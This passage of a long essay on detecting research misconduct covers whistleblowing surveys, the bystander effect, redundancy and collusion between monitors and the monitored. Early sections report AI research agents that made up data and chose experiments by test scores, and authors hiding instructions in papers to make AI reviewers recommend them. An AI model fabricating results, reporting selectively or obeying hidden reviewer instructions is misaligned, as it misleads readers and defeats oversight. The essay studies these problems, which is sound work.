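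The researchers found no sign that either system was trying to deceive. According to the log of one Agent Laboratory run, the data was made up to speed up training. Misconduct, by the usual definition that Fanelli sets out, requires an intention to deceive, so this may not qualify, even though it misleads the reader just as badly.

Both systems also reported results selectively. Each runs several experiments and then scores them to choose which to pursue or write up. Good practice keeps test results out of that choice, because picking the best of many test scores makes a method look better than it is. Luo and colleagues took sets of five experiments, ranked from best to worst, and swapped the test scores so that the worst experiment had the highest. The AI Scientist never chose the worst experiment before the swap and chose it 49% of the time afterwards. Agent Laboratory's rate rose from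 1% to 10%.

A reader sees only the winning experiment, as Martin's reviewer sees only nine mice. To measure how much this matters, the researchers built a checker from an AI model and gave it 200 projects for each of four kinds of flaw, half with the flaw and half without. It judged each project twice, once from the paper alone and once from the paper, logs and code. The table gives the share of flawed projects it flagged and, after the slash, the share of sound projects it flagged by mistake.

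| Flaw | Paper alone | Paper, logs and code |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing easy benchmarks | 67% / 52% | 87% / 42% |
| Training on the test data | 47% / 56% | 83% / 22% |
| Misusing measures of success | 42% / 44% | 76% / 29% |
| Reporting only the best test results | 32% / 25% | 67% / 27% |
| All four | 47% / 44% | 78% / 30% |

The checker was right 51% of the time when it had only the paper, which is about chance, and 74% of the time when it also had the logs and code. A newer model would probably do better in both cases, but no model working from the paper alone can recover information the paper omits.

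Even the better result would cause trouble at a real journal, where most papers would presumably be sound. If 50 papers in 1,000 had one of these flaws, the checker would catch 39 of them but also flag 285 sound papers. Somebody would have to investigate all 324 flagged papers, and only about one accusation in eight would be correct.

Luo and colleagues recommend that journals require the logs and code of any research that an AI system has done. This would take less work than requiring a human laboratory's notebooks, since the system can record each step as it works. But the logs must be genuine, and a dishonest author could edit them. To create enough flawed examples, the researchers themselves planted some flaws and altered the logs to match.

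Shah presented the findings at a research-integrity conference in May 2026. According to Library Learning Space (2026), the misbehaviour took a lot of investigation to uncover, so scientists who use these tools could unknowingly publish made-up data. Samuel Schmidgall, who helped develop Agent Laboratory, said in *AI科研智能体违反科研诚信准则* (Jones, 2026) that the findings deserve serious attention and that such tools already carry plenty of disclaimers.

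### AI reviewers

AI systems have also begun to write reviews. At Agents4Science, an online conference in October 2025, AI agents did most of the research and wrote the first round of reviews, and human reviewers then assessed the best submissions. Science News' *A conference just tested AI agents’ ability to do science* reports that the organisers accepted 48 of 314 papers. The conference showed that AI reviewers can sort many papers, but checking whether they sorted them well would take a test like Schroter's planted errors.

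The AI reviewers that Luo and colleagues surveyed read only the finished manuscript, so, like human reviewers, they can't see what it leaves out. They can also be manipulated by hidden text. Some researchers have hidden instructions in their papers telling AI reviewers to recommend them, and tests suggest that this works well. Human reviewers can be biased or lazy, or even belong to rings that trade favourable reports, but they won't follow instructions they can't see.

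### What review is good for

Defenders of peer review can fairly say that reviewers are there to judge whether a study is sound and worth publishing, assuming the authors did what they describe. *The Levelt critique of social psychology is "sloppy science"*, an opinion piece in Univers, defends Stapel's reviewers on these grounds. It argues that fraud is so rare that reviewers don't think of it, that they see one paper at a time, and that fraudsters tend to predict plausible effects. The investigators already knew they were reading the work of a fraud.

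This defence is good against the charge that reviewers missed copied data. It is weaker for averages that were identical to four decimal places, because a reviewer could have seen those in a single paper. Fraud has also passed review in other fields. *Peer Review* notes that *Science* published two fraudulent stem-cell papers by Hwang Woo-Suk.

The evidence that peer review improves papers is limited. *Peer Review* cites a Cochrane review that found little evidence that it ensures the quality of biomedical research. This is partly because few trials have been run, so the lack of evidence doesn't show that review has no effect. The guide to reviewing randomised trials describes a trial in which an additional review based on reporting guidelines may have improved papers slightly, but the result was inconclusive. Asking an author to explain how she assigned patients to groups will usually make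 her paper clearer, even if the reviewer can't tell whether the explanation is true.

Review may also deter some fraud that it wouldn't detect. In the Dutch survey, researchers who thought reviewers were likely to detect misconduct had lower odds of committing it (odds ratio 0.62). This is a correlation, and causation could run the other way, since researchers who have got fabricated data past a reviewer may conclude that detection is unlikely.

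Checking the data behind every paper would take reviewers much longer than the two hours they now spend on a review. In the Stapel investigation, three committees and six statisticians took more than a year to examine one man's publications, even with help from every co-author they asked.

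## Why do people who see misconduct stay silent?

The three young researchers who exposed Stapel were insiders, and insiders expose more business fraud than any other group, including the auditors and regulators whose job is to find it. That counts in favour of mutual monitoring, but surveys of doctors and scientists show that many people who see misconduct never report it.

### Who exposes corporate fraud?

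Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2010), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, studied every reported fraud in large American companies between 1996 and 2004 to find out who had exposed it. In a 2007 working paper of the same title, they credited employees with exposing 19% of the cases, industry regulators with 16%, and auditors and the media with 14% each. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices American securities markets, exposed only 6%.

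Access to information partly explains the employees' lead. An employee sees invoices and overhears arguments that never reach a regulator. But people with an explicit mandate to find fraud discovered only 35% of cases before the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, the 2002 law Congress passed in response to the Enron scandal, and slightly more than half afterwards. So employees probably also led because those people had been doing so little.

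ACFE's *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026), a report by the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners, draws on 2,402 cases of people defrauding the organisations they worked for. Tips led to the discovery of 43% of these frauds, and 55% of the tips came from employees, so employees' tips uncovered about 24% of all the cases (0.43 × 0.55). Another 14% of tips were anonymous. Even if every anonymous tipster was an employee, the share would only rise to about 30%. Internal audit found 15% of the frauds and external audit 2%, although 83% of the organisations had outside auditors checking their financial statements. (Catching thieves on the staff is not the main purpose of such an audit, so this is less damning than it looks.)

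In both collections, employees reported well under half of the cases. That is more than any other group reported, but less than one would expect if peers were the best detectors. Some of these employees were not the culprit's peers, since a bookkeeper who reports the finance director counts as an employee.

Both collections also leave out every fraud that nobody found. Suppose a group of companies suffers 1,000 frauds. Colleagues witness 500 of them and report 50, and auditors find another 50. Colleagues account for half of all detected frauds, although they kept quiet about nine in ten of those they saw. If they had witnessed only 50 frauds and reported every one, they would still account for half.

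Tips also tend to come late. According to ACFE, frauds uncovered by a tip had typically run for 12 months, compared with six or seven months for those caught by surveillance or automated monitoring. Colleagues may have taken most of a year to notice, or they may have noticed early and said nothing, and finding out which requires asking the witnesses.

### How many witnesses report?

DesRoches, Rao and colleagues (2010), in *Physicians' Perceptions, Preparedness for Reporting, and Experiences*, asked American doctors about colleagues who were unfit to practise because of incompetence, illness, alcohol or drugs. Of 2,938 eligible doctors, 1,891 replied. In the previous three years, 309 of them (17%) had direct personal knowledge of such a colleague in their own hospital, group or practice. About two-thirds of those doctors (204) said they had reported the most recent case to a hospital, a professional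 society or another authority.

Many American states require doctors to report impaired colleagues, as does the profession's code of ethics. About a third of these witnesses kept quiet despite this duty. The real proportion is probably higher, because people don't like to admit breaking a rule. But nobody checked whether the colleagues really were unfit, and some doctors may have mistaken a disagreement about treatment for incompetence.

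Scientists seem to report less often. *Observing and Reporting Suspected Misconduct in Biomedical Research* (Wells, 2006) describes a survey for the US Office of Research Integrity (ORI), which oversees misconduct cases in research funded by the federal health department. Titus, Wells and Rhoades published its main findings in *Nature* in 2008. The researchers wrote to 4,298 scientists who led projects funded by the National Institutes of Health (NIH), one per department so that no two would describe the same incident. Of the 2,212 who gave usable answers, 192 described 265 incidents in their own departments over three years. Two reviewers compared these descriptions with the federal definition of misconduct (fabrication, falsification and plagiarism) and excluded 64, leaving 201 incidents from 164 scientists.

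Of these incidents, 58% had been reported to the institution and 37% had not. The scientists were unsure about the rest or did not answer. They had reported only 49 themselves, because someone else had often done so. If we leave out the 67 incidents that someone else reported and the few uncertain ones, the scientists reported 49 of 124, or about 40%.

In these surveys, *t*, the reporting step in the detection chain, is very roughly 0.4 to 0.7. That is a serious loss, but Wells's figures suggest a larger one after institutions receive reports. He extrapolated from the survey to the roughly 155,000 people working on NIH grants and estimated about 2,300 suspicious incidents a year, of which institutions would hear about 1,350. Yet institutions reported only about 114 allegations a year to ORI, and ORI made about 12 findings of misconduct.

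If the extrapolation is roughly right, more cases drop out after being reported than because nobody reports them. Some should drop out, since a suspicion can be wrong and an institution may have good reasons to clear the accused. The estimate also assumes that senior scientists' observations hold for everyone on a grant, including technicians. Still, it is hard to believe that more than 1,200 reports a year all had innocent explanations.

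### Who speaks up?

Ana would not have been in Wells's sample. About 94% of his scientists were senior, and he warns that postdoctoral researchers, students and technicians might give a very different account. A survey of more than 1,100 researchers at eight European universities did include younger people. According to Chemistry World, those aged 21 to 29 said they had reported a third of the misconduct they witnessed. Researchers well past the doctorate can be cautious too, since full professors said they had reported two-thirds but associate professors only 37%.

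Junior researchers do much of the work at the bench, so they are well placed to see misconduct, but they are also the least likely to report it. This is a problem for mutual monitoring in laboratories.

DesRoches and colleagues found a similar pattern among doctors in weaker positions. About three-quarters of witnesses in hospitals and medical schools had reported their colleague, but only 44% of those who worked alone or with one partner had. Doctors in small practices may depend on the colleague for referrals, or may not know whom to tell. Among witnesses who had graduated from foreign medical schools, 45% had reported their colleague, compared with 73% of graduates of American ones.

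The strength of the evidence also matters. The European researchers were more likely to report clear-cut misbehaviour, such as plagiarism or falsified data. Copied text is easy to prove because anyone can compare the two versions. Ana can only say that she remembers twelve rows in a file that now has nine, and Martin will have an explanation for the difference.

### Fear and futility

DesRoches and colleagues also asked the 309 doctors why they had stayed silent, if they ever had during the three years. The most common reason, which 58 gave, was that they thought someone else was taking care of the problem, a form of the bystander effect. Forty-six thought nothing would happen if they reported, 36 feared retribution, 30 said it was not their responsibility, and 27 thought the colleague's punishment would be excessive.

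These percentages (19% for the most common reason) are shares of all 309 doctors, but only about 105 of them had not reported their latest case. The comparison is loose, because the question about reasons covered any case in the three years and doctors could give several reasons. Even so, each reason must have been much more common among doctors who stayed silent than the published percentages suggest.

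Mayer, Nurmohamed and colleagues (2013), who studied company employees, also stress futility and fear of retaliation. The University of Michigan's *Blowing the whistle on bad behavior takes more than guts* describes the first of their three studies, in which employees of a multinational company rated how ethical their supervisors and co-workers were and said how likely they would be to speak up about wrongdoing. Those who rated either their supervisors or their co-workers poorly were significantly less willing to speak up. So an honest boss is not enough when the rest of the team disapproves of informers, as in the police code of silence.

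People who see misconduct may stay silent because they think reporting it is futile. Whistleblowing only works if someone can act on it, and a witness may believe that everyone they could tell is powerless or on the culprit's side.

Fear of retaliation is often realistic. In one study by ORI, 47 of 68 people who had reported research misconduct suffered some adverse consequence. *Antecedents and Outcomes of Retaliation Against Whistleblowers*, which examined military and civilian employees of a large US base, links retaliation to a lack of support from others for both men and women. Among men, those with little power suffered more retaliation. Among women, those who reported serious wrongdoing did too, so the most important reports may bring the most retaliation. Women who had suffered retaliation were also more likely to blow the whistle again through outside channels, so punishing an internal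 complaint may lead to an external one.

*Whistleblowing in Science* points out that reporting misconduct can also harm colleagues and researchers associated with the culprit. If the journal retracts Martin's paper, the two students who helped with it lose a publication, and they may blame the person who reported it.

A simple calculation shows how fear and futility combine. As before, let *a* be the chance that the person Ana tells will act. Let *B* be what a correction is worth to her, *R* any reward she gets if her report succeeds, *r* the chance of retaliation, and *C* what retaliation would cost her. If she weighs only these things, she reports when

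$$a(B + R) > rC$$

With made-up values of *a* = 0.3, *B* = 50, *r* = 0.5 and *C* = 100, and no reward, Ana's expected benefit from reporting is 15 and her expected harm is 50, so she keeps quiet. If the university halves the risk of retaliation, the expected harm falls to 25, which is still more than 15. If it instead doubles the chance of a proper response, the expected benefit rises to 30, which is still less than 50. If it does both, the benefit of 30 exceeds the harm of 25 and she reports. A university that brings in strong protections but ignores the reports it receives may therefore see almost no change in reporting.

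### What people say they would do

Much of the research on whistleblowing asks people what they would do in an imaginary case. DesRoches said in Medscape's *Would you report an impaired physician* that hypothetical questions often get idealised answers. *Whistleblowing in Organizations* (Mesmer-Magnus and Viswesvaran, 2005) pooled 193 correlations from 26 samples, covering 18,781 people, and found that features of the person, the setting and the wrongdoing were more strongly related to whether people said they would report than to whether they actually had.

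Surveys in which people say they would much sooner report a serious offence than a trivial one therefore probably overstate the real difference. The same caution applies to Mayer's study of multinational employees, who were also predicting their own behaviour. Mesmer-Magnus and Viswesvaran also found, to their surprise, that people who were closer to the wrongdoer were more willing to report. This finding is about intentions, but it would be excellent news for mutual monitoring if it also held for action.

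Oelrich (2021) argues in *Intention without action* that scholars keep repeating the claim that intentions do not predict behaviour, though they had done little to test it since 2005.

In the survey of doctors, those from underrepresented minorities agreed with the duty to report about as often as other doctors (58% against 64%, a difference that could easily be chance). But among doctors who knew of an unfit colleague, 47% of the minority doctors had reported, against 68% of the others. Only 27 minority doctors knew of one, so the size of the gap is uncertain. The gap suggests that two groups can hold similar principles but act on them at different rates, perhaps because one has more to fear.

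If so, lectures on integrity are a weak remedy for silence. Most silent witnesses may already believe that they ought to speak.

### Protection and rewards

An easier remedy is to make sure people know where to report misconduct. Among the scientists Wells studied, someone had reported the incident in 71% of cases where the witness had read the institution's misconduct policy, but in 42% where the witness had not. This gap probably overstates the effect of reading the policy, because people who have decided to report tend to look up the rules first.

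In Wells's survey, the most common suggestion for making reporting more likely was to protect or hide the identity of the person reporting, which made up about a fifth of all suggestions. But anonymity has limits in a small group. If only Ana and one other person could open the spreadsheet, Martin can easily guess who reported the problem.

Hotlines and similar channels seem to help companies. In ACFE's cases, organisations with a formal reporting mechanism lost a median of $100,000 to a fraud that lasted 11 months, compared with $150,000 over 17 months for those without one. Organisations with hotlines are likely to have other controls too, so hotlines may explain only part of the difference.

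Rewards are much rarer. Only 14% of the organisations in ACFE's report offered them, and only 36 of the scientists' 2,733 suggestions mentioned rewarding people who report. Yet the evidence for paying people who report is fairly good. The US False Claims Act lets a private person sue someone who has defrauded the government and keep a share of what the government recovers. Dyck and colleagues found that such incentives affected who detected fraud and did not increase frivolous suits, and suggested extending them to corporate fraud in general. Congress later created awards for tips to the SEC.

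Ana's calculation multiplies a reward by *a*, the chance that somebody acts. With the original values, she would need a reward of about 117 before reporting was worthwhile, and if *a* fell to 0.1 she would need 450. The False Claims Act partly avoids this problem because the witness can go to court without waiting for an integrity officer. It also discourages false reports to some extent, since an accuser who cannot prove the fraud wastes time and money.

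The False Claims Act can apply to scientific research, because falsified results in a federal grant application may amount to a false claim on public money. It is much less useful when a private company pays for the research and the public bears the risk.

### Staff at AI companies

AI developers are mostly private companies, and their employees can see things that no regulator sees, such as a worrying test result before managers decide what to publish. California's SB 53, a law on the most capable AI models, forbids developers from retaliating against certain employees who disclose a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law. These employees may report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, or someone inside the company with the power to investigate. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

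The updates are a sensible response to the belief that reporting won't change anything. DesRoches and colleagues similarly recommended giving doctors confidential feedback on the outcomes of their reports. But SB 53 protects only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who discovers a problem while doing other work, as Ana did, may have to rely on more general employment law. SB 53 also offers no reward, so an employee with a lot of company stock could still lose a lot of money by speaking up.

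Staff can report suspected breaches of the EU's AI Act to the European Commission's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose AI models. The office's online reporting tool is confidential and accepts anonymous reports. Unlike internal reports, which go to the employer, these go to an outside body with legal powers over the developer.

Outsiders will find it hard to judge how well either arrangement works, because confidential reports leave few public traces. If no case becomes public, the staff may have had nothing to report, the authorities may have settled the matter quietly, or someone may have seen a problem and, like 58 of the doctors, assumed that somebody else was taking care of it.

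## Does adding more watchers help?

Several witnesses may be no more likely than one to report misconduct if each leaves it to the others. Suppose instead that each witness has a 40% chance of reporting, whatever the others do. Five witnesses would then all stay silent about 8% of the time, and ten would do so less than 1% of the time. But the doctors who left an unfit colleague for somebody else to deal with did take the others into account, so this calculation doesn't apply to them.

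### The volunteer's dilemma

*Volunteer's Dilemma* (Diekmann, 1985) models this problem as a game. Every witness gains *b* if anyone reports, and each one who reports loses a smaller amount, *c*. They decide without knowing what the others will do. If Ana is the only witness, she reports, because *b* − *c* is more than the zero she would get by staying silent. If there are other witnesses, each witness would prefer that someone else report.

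Suppose each of *n* witnesses stays silent with probability *q*. Ana gets *b* − *c* for certain if she reports. If she stays silent, she gets *b* unless the other *n* − 1 are all silent too. She is willing to leave her choice to chance only if the two options are worth the same:

$$b - c = b\,(1 - q^{\,n-1})$$

So *q* is (*c*/*b*)^(1/(*n*−1)), and each witness reports with probability 1 − (*c*/*b*)^(1/(*n*−1)). The chance that nobody reports is

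$$q^{\,n} = \left(\frac{c}{b}\right)^{\frac{n}{n-1}}$$

Economists call this a symmetric equilibrium because everyone behaves the same way and nobody can do better by changing their behavior alone. The table shows the results when the burden of reporting is half its benefit and when it is a tenth.

| Witnesses | Each reports (*c*/*b* = 0.5) | Nobody reports (*c*/*b* = 0.5) | Nobody reports (*c*/*b* = 0.1) |
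|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 50% | 25% | 1% |
| 5 | 16% | 42% | 6% |
| 10 | 7% | 46% | 8% |
| 100 | 0.7% | 50% | 10% |

Adding witnesses raises the chance that nobody reports, though that chance never exceeds *c*/*b*. It doesn't make Ana better off either. Her expected payoff is the same whether she reports or stays silent, and reporting always gives her *b* − *c*, so that is all she can expect in a group of any size.

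*Single-payer Volunteers' Dilemma* (Bergstrom, 2012) shows that the chance that everyone stays silent rises with the size of the group, even when several people can come forward anonymously and only one of them has to face the consequences. Such an arrangement might still make colleagues bolder.

Among other simplifications, the game assumes that every witness has the same amount to gain and lose. A real laboratory may include someone who cares much more than the others, or who has already accepted a job elsewhere. People may also not behave as the equilibrium requires.

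### What bystanders do

Diekmann's game was partly meant to explain an earlier psychology experiment. In *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*, Darley and Latané (1968) put each student alone in a small room to discuss college life with others over an intercom. The other voices were recordings. One of them, a young man who had mentioned that he was prone to seizures, began to stammer, choke and beg for help. Only his microphone was live, so the student couldn't find out what anyone else was doing. To report the emergency, she only had to leave the room and tell an assistant at the end of the corridor.

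Of the students who thought they were the only witness, 85% reported before the victim's microphone cut off, compared with 62% of those who thought one other person was listening and 31% of those who thought four others were. People's tendency to act less often when they think others could is called the bystander effect.

The victim needs only one witness to act. If each witness has a chance *p* of reporting, the chance that at least one of *n* witnesses reports is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*, which is 85% for one witness, 86% for two and 84% for five. Each witness was less likely to act when there were others, and this almost exactly offset the larger number of witnesses. Help was also slower with more witnesses. After 45 seconds, about half of the lone witnesses had reported, but none of those who thought they were one of five had.

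These results are a little better than Diekmann's formula suggests. With two witnesses, the formula makes each one's chance of silence equal to *c*/*b*, so the experiment implies a *c*/*b* of 0.38. The formula then gives a 30% chance that five witnesses all stay silent, while the estimate from the experiment is 16%. But the largest condition had only 13 students, and the groups are hypothetical, since each student was really alone.

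The students who did nothing still cared about the victim. Many had trembling hands and asked whether the victim was all right, and Darley and Latané thought they had not yet decided whether to act. Students in the larger groups said the presence of others had not affected them. If people don't notice the effect in themselves, surveys will understate it, and more than 58 of the doctors may have been waiting for a colleague to act.

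*The Bystander-Effect* (Fischer, Krueger and colleagues, 2011) pooled 105 results from more than 7,700 participants. On average, the presence of others reduced helping by a modest 0.35 of a standard deviation. The effect was weaker when the situation looked dangerous, when the perpetrator was present, and when the bystanders were not strangers.

An experiment by Fischer shows that danger can change how a second bystander affects the chance of help. As The Psychologist reports, participants saw a man start to get violent with a woman. When he was small and skinny, 50% of those sitting alone went to help, compared with 6% of those sitting with somebody else. When he was large and brutal, the figures were 44% and 40%. If two real bystanders behaved at those rates independently, the woman would get help 12% of the time when the man was small, down from 50% with one bystander, and 64% of the time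 when he was large, up from 44%.

Evidence from filmed street conflicts is more encouraging still. In *Would I be Helped?*, Philpot, Liebst and colleagues examined security-camera recordings of 219 public conflicts in Amsterdam, Cape Town and Lancaster. In 90.9% of them, at least one bystander tried to calm things down or help a victim. The odds of this were 10% higher with each extra bystander, so odds of ten to one would become eleven to one. This is only a correlation, and the researchers counted gestures as slight as an open hand. The cameras also mostly covered nightlife districts, where many bystanders may have been drunk.

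Scientific misconduct is usually more like the case with the skinny man than the one with the large man. Three missing rows put nobody in obvious danger, and it's easy to imagine an innocent explanation. A colleague of Martin's also can't tell whether Ana has already written to the integrity officer, whereas people in the street can see that nobody has stepped in yet. But Ana's colleagues know one another, which should make the bystander effect weaker.

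### Faults that everyone misses

However willing people are to report, they can't report something that none of them recognises. Suppose each of five reviewers misses 30% of the faults in a manuscript. If one reviewer's misses are unrelated to another's, the share that all five miss is

$$0.3^5 \approx 0.0024$$

or 0.24%. Now suppose that 20% of faults are invisible to all five, perhaps because they learned the same bad habits as students. Each still misses 30% overall. The invisible faults account for 20 points of that, so the other 10 points come from the remaining 80% of faults, of which each reviewer misses 0.1/0.8, or 12.5%. The share that all five miss is

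$$0.2 + 0.8 \times 0.125^5 \approx 0.20002$$

so the group misses about 20% of faults, more than eighty times as many as before. The second reviewer reduces the figure from 30% to 21%, and those who come after her achieve almost nothing.

To discover this shared blind spot, an editor would have to plant errors and check whether the reviewers miss the same ones. Two independent reviewers would both miss 9% of the errors, while two with the blind spot would both miss 21%. Testing the reviewers one at a time would not reveal the difference, because each misses 30% either way.

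She could then replace one of the five with someone from another field. If the newcomer also misses 30% of faults, but her misses are unrelated to theirs, the group misses only about 6% (0.2 × 0.3). Even a poor reviewer who missed 60% of faults would reduce the group's misses to 12%, which is better than adding a hundred more colleagues with the old training. The same calculation applies to AI agents that check one another, since copies of one model may well overlook the same things.

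When reviewers miss a real fault, it can be hard to tell whether they shared a blind spot or didn't try hard enough. NASA's Genesis spacecraft crashed, apparently because its switches were upside down, even though more than 100 people had helped review it. Norman (2004), in *With safety and security, more can be less*, suspects that the reviewers missed the fault partly because there were so many of them, and that fewer would have done better. But if, for example, they all worked from the same faulty drawing, ten careful reviewers would have missed it too.

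### Can extra guards reduce security?

Norman was commenting on an article about nuclear security. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, many experts wanted more guards at American nuclear sites. Sagan (2004), in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, warned that extra guards could make the sites less secure, because redundancy (having backups in case one part fails) can backfire.

One danger is that a backup brings new ways for the whole system to fail. Farnam Street's *An Introduction to the Mental Model of Redundancy (with examples)* quotes Sagan's example of a jet, in which he assumes that 40% of engine failures, such as fires, destroy the other engines too. Suppose the jet can fly on one engine and each has a 10% chance of failing, which is absurdly high but keeps the sums simple. With *n* engines, the chance of a crash is

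$$1 - 0.96^n + 0.06^n$$

The first two terms give the chance that at least one engine fails destructively, and the last gives the chance that all the engines fail together, but harmlessly. The result is 10% with one engine, 8.2% with two and 11.5% with three. Boeing used this kind of analysis when it gave the 777 two engines.

Among guards, the equivalent of a fire is an insider who helps the attackers. Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, replied to Sagan that one traitor is a serious problem among five guards but need not be among twenty. A large force can also require that nobody does critical work alone. This is a good answer where the other guards can overpower the traitor, but it doesn't help when a single leak does all the damage. If ten colleagues know that the university is about to inspect Martin's laptop, any one of them could warn him.

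Sagan's next worry was shirking, the same problem as the bystander effect. In his model, a lone guard is 75% effective, and each additional guard lowers every guard's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. Bunn pointed out that changing this assumption slightly gives a very different result. The table shows the chance that at least one guard is effective if each additional guard subtracts 15 points from everyone's effectiveness, as Sagan assumed, or multiplies it by 0.85 or 0.95, as Bunn suggested.

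| Guards | Subtract 15 points | Multiply by 0.85 | Multiply by 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% | 97% |
| 4 | 76% | 92% | 98% |
| 5 | 56% | 92% | 99% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% |

Bunn wrote that no public data could show which column was right for guards, though mock attacks might provide some. The bystander studies offer a rough test. In Darley and Latané's experiment, the reporting rate fell from 85% to 31% as four witnesses joined the first. That is about 13.5 points per added witness, close to Sagan's 15. If the rate had kept falling at that pace, nobody would have reported in a group of eight. But Philpot and colleagues counted an average of about 16 bystanders at each street conflict, and nearly a quarter of them intervened. Shirking seems to be real, but the collapse in Sagan's model appears to result from subtracting the same number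 of points for each added guard.

Sagan also argued that people take greater risks when they feel protected. In 1986, engineers at the company that made the space shuttle Challenger's booster rockets warned that cold weather might make a rubber seal slower to close a joint. Four managers first favoured postponing the launch, then changed their minds when a NASA official reminded them that the joint had a second seal. The cold weakened both seals and the shuttle exploded. Other accounts blame pressure to launch on time, or a culture in which engineers had to prove that a launch was unsafe. Whatever the managers' main motive, they treated the second seal as independent protection even though it was vulnerable to the same cold. A university that stops auditing data because colleagues monitor one another could make a similar mistake.

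Ghaffarzadegan, in *How a System Backfires*, simulated a guard force with all three mechanisms. Infiltration by insiders made security fall as the force grew. Shirking wasted effort and made the infiltration problem worse. Overconfidence did no harm alone but made the system easier for insiders to damage. These results depend on the simulation's assumptions, which not everyone accepts. Yellman (2006), in *Redundancy in Designs*, thought the case against redundancy was overstated.

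### Getting more from extra watchers

Making reporting less burdensome helps more than adding witnesses. In Diekmann's game, if a university cuts *c*/*b* from 0.5 to 0.1, the chance that ten witnesses all stay silent falls from 46% to 8%, a drop that adding witnesses could not produce.

Naming a responsible person also helps. The game has other equilibria, in which one particular witness always reports and the rest never do. Diekmann (1993) notes that groups usually can't reach these without coordination, and a rota is a simple way to coordinate. If everyone knows that Ana is responsible for comparing this month's spreadsheet with the cage records, she can't assume that someone else has done it. She is then in the same position as the lone witness, who reports whenever *b* is greater than *c*.

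A single named person may still be careless, or Martin may persuade her to agree with him. The laboratory could name a second person, as long as the two work from different records and don't see each other's results. If both check only the spreadsheet, and Martin deleted the rows before he shared it, neither will find anything wrong.

Diekmann's game also assumes that one report is enough, but at Tilburg the first warnings about Stapel came to nothing. A second report can make the first more credible and harder to ignore. People may also be braver when they aren't alone. Bunn cites interviews in which guards at some American nuclear plants said they would probably run from an attack, because they expected to be hopelessly outgunned and thought their colleagues would run too. He argues that they would be much more likely to stay and fight if there were enough of them to win.

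## When do watchers and watched protect one another?

Extra watchers don't help if the people they watch can buy their silence. In *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies*, Tirole (1985) analysed this problem using a model with three people: a principal who wants some work done well, an agent who does it, and a supervisor who sees things about the work that the principal cannot.

In one of his examples, a factory worker makes parts and an engineer tests a sample for faults. The owner sees only that the parts arrive. If the engineer and the worker have no private dealings, the owner can pay the engineer a fixed wage, which gives her no reason to lie. He can then pay the worker less when the engineer reports many faults, which encourages the worker to take care.

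But the worker now has a reason to bribe the engineer for a better report, and an engineer on a fixed wage gains from even a small bribe. Tirole concludes that the owner would learn nothing from her and would not hire her, though he calls this an extreme case. If the owner later learns something about quality, perhaps from customers' complaints, he can tie the engineer's pay to it.

### The price of silence

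Let *R* be the supervisor's reward for reporting misconduct, and *G* the most that the agent would pay to prevent the report. Let *f* be what the supervisor gets out of each unit the agent spends on her. A supervisor who cares only about these payments reports if

$$R > fG$$

With cash, *f* is 1, so the reward must exceed the most the agent would pay. Suppose exposure would cost Martin 80. A reward of 60 is too small, because he can offer the watcher 70 and both of them gain. Doubling his punishment to 160 may not deter him, since he can still buy her silence for a little over 60.

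Most people who collude don't pay each other in cash, because the payments could be used as evidence against them. Tirole's examples are mainly favours: workers spare their foreman strikes and complaints, a doctoral student writes papers for an adviser, and a defence contractor hires the official who used to oversee it. The contractor can always claim that it hired the official for his talent. Tirole also cites the sociologist Michel Crozier, who found that foremen in the French tobacco monopoly usually sided with their workers, so it was hard to learn from them what happened in their shops.

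A favour is often worth less to the person who receives it than the giver spends on it. If *f* is 0.5, the 80 that Martin would spend is worth 40 to the watcher, so a reward of 60 is enough to outweigh it.

Inefficient favours also make it harder to cheat the reward scheme. Suppose the reward for reporting is 100 and colleagues can pay each other in cash. Martin could commit an offence on purpose and let Ana report it. She would give him 80 to cover his punishment, leaving 20 for them to share. If she can repay him only in favours that lose half their value, covering his punishment would cost her 160. In this example, any reward between 40 and 160 makes honest reporting worthwhile without making staged offences profitable, whereas no reward does both when colleagues can pay in cash.

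The watched party can also pay the supervisor before there is anything to report. *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency* (Bac and Kucuksenel, 2006) extends Tirole's model to a supervisor who is paid not to monitor. This is harder to prove than a false report, because she can truthfully say she saw nothing.

### When each has something on the other

In Tirole's model, the supervisor watches the agent, but the agent doesn't watch her. Colleagues watch each other, so each can agree not to report the other in exchange for the same favor. American accounting firms could have made the same deal when they inspected one another.

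Suppose Ana has also left out some awkward results, and Martin knows it. Let *v* be what their mutual cover is worth to her in each period, and let *δ* be the value today of one unit that she will receive next period. If she reports him, she loses the cover in every later period:

$$\delta v + \delta^2 v + \delta^3 v + \dots = \frac{\delta v}{1-\delta}$$

With made-up values of *v* = 10 and *δ* = 0.9, the loss is 90, so the reward for reporting must exceed 90 even though the cover is worth only 10 per period.

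Turnover weakens the arrangement. If there is a one-in-five chance each period that either of them leaves, *δ* falls to 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 and the loss to about 26. Anonymity can also help. If the whole laboratory covers for its members, and the others would identify Ana as the source only three times in ten, her expected loss is 27. Anonymity helps less if only Martin covered for her, because she loses that cover when the university dismisses him, whether or not he knows who reported him.

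Martin may also take revenge by reporting Ana. Suppose each of them would lose a further 100 if exposed. Ana then loses 190 if she reports him and can't lose more than that by staying silent, so she stays silent. If the university pardons whoever confesses first, she loses only the 90 that Martin's cover is worth to her when she reports. She still loses 190 if she stays silent and Martin confesses first. She should therefore report if she thinks the chance of that is above 90/190, or about 47%. Martin can make the same calculation, which gives each of them more reason to suspect the other.

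Competition authorities use this suspicion against cartels. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* describes how the European Commission fined European truck makers €2.93 billion in 2016 for coordinating prices. One of them, MAN, avoided a fine of about €1.2 billion because it had revealed the cartel. But such leniency works only if members believe someone outside the cartel will punish those who don't confess.

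Tirole concludes more generally that long relationships make unspoken bargains easier to keep. He thinks this partly explains why organisations move supervisors between jobs and hire consultants, who soon leave. An anonymous journal referee similarly deals with the author only once. The drawback is that newcomers know less. Working beside Martin for years teaches Ana which exclusions are justified, but it also makes his goodwill more valuable to her.

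### Reviewers who trade favours

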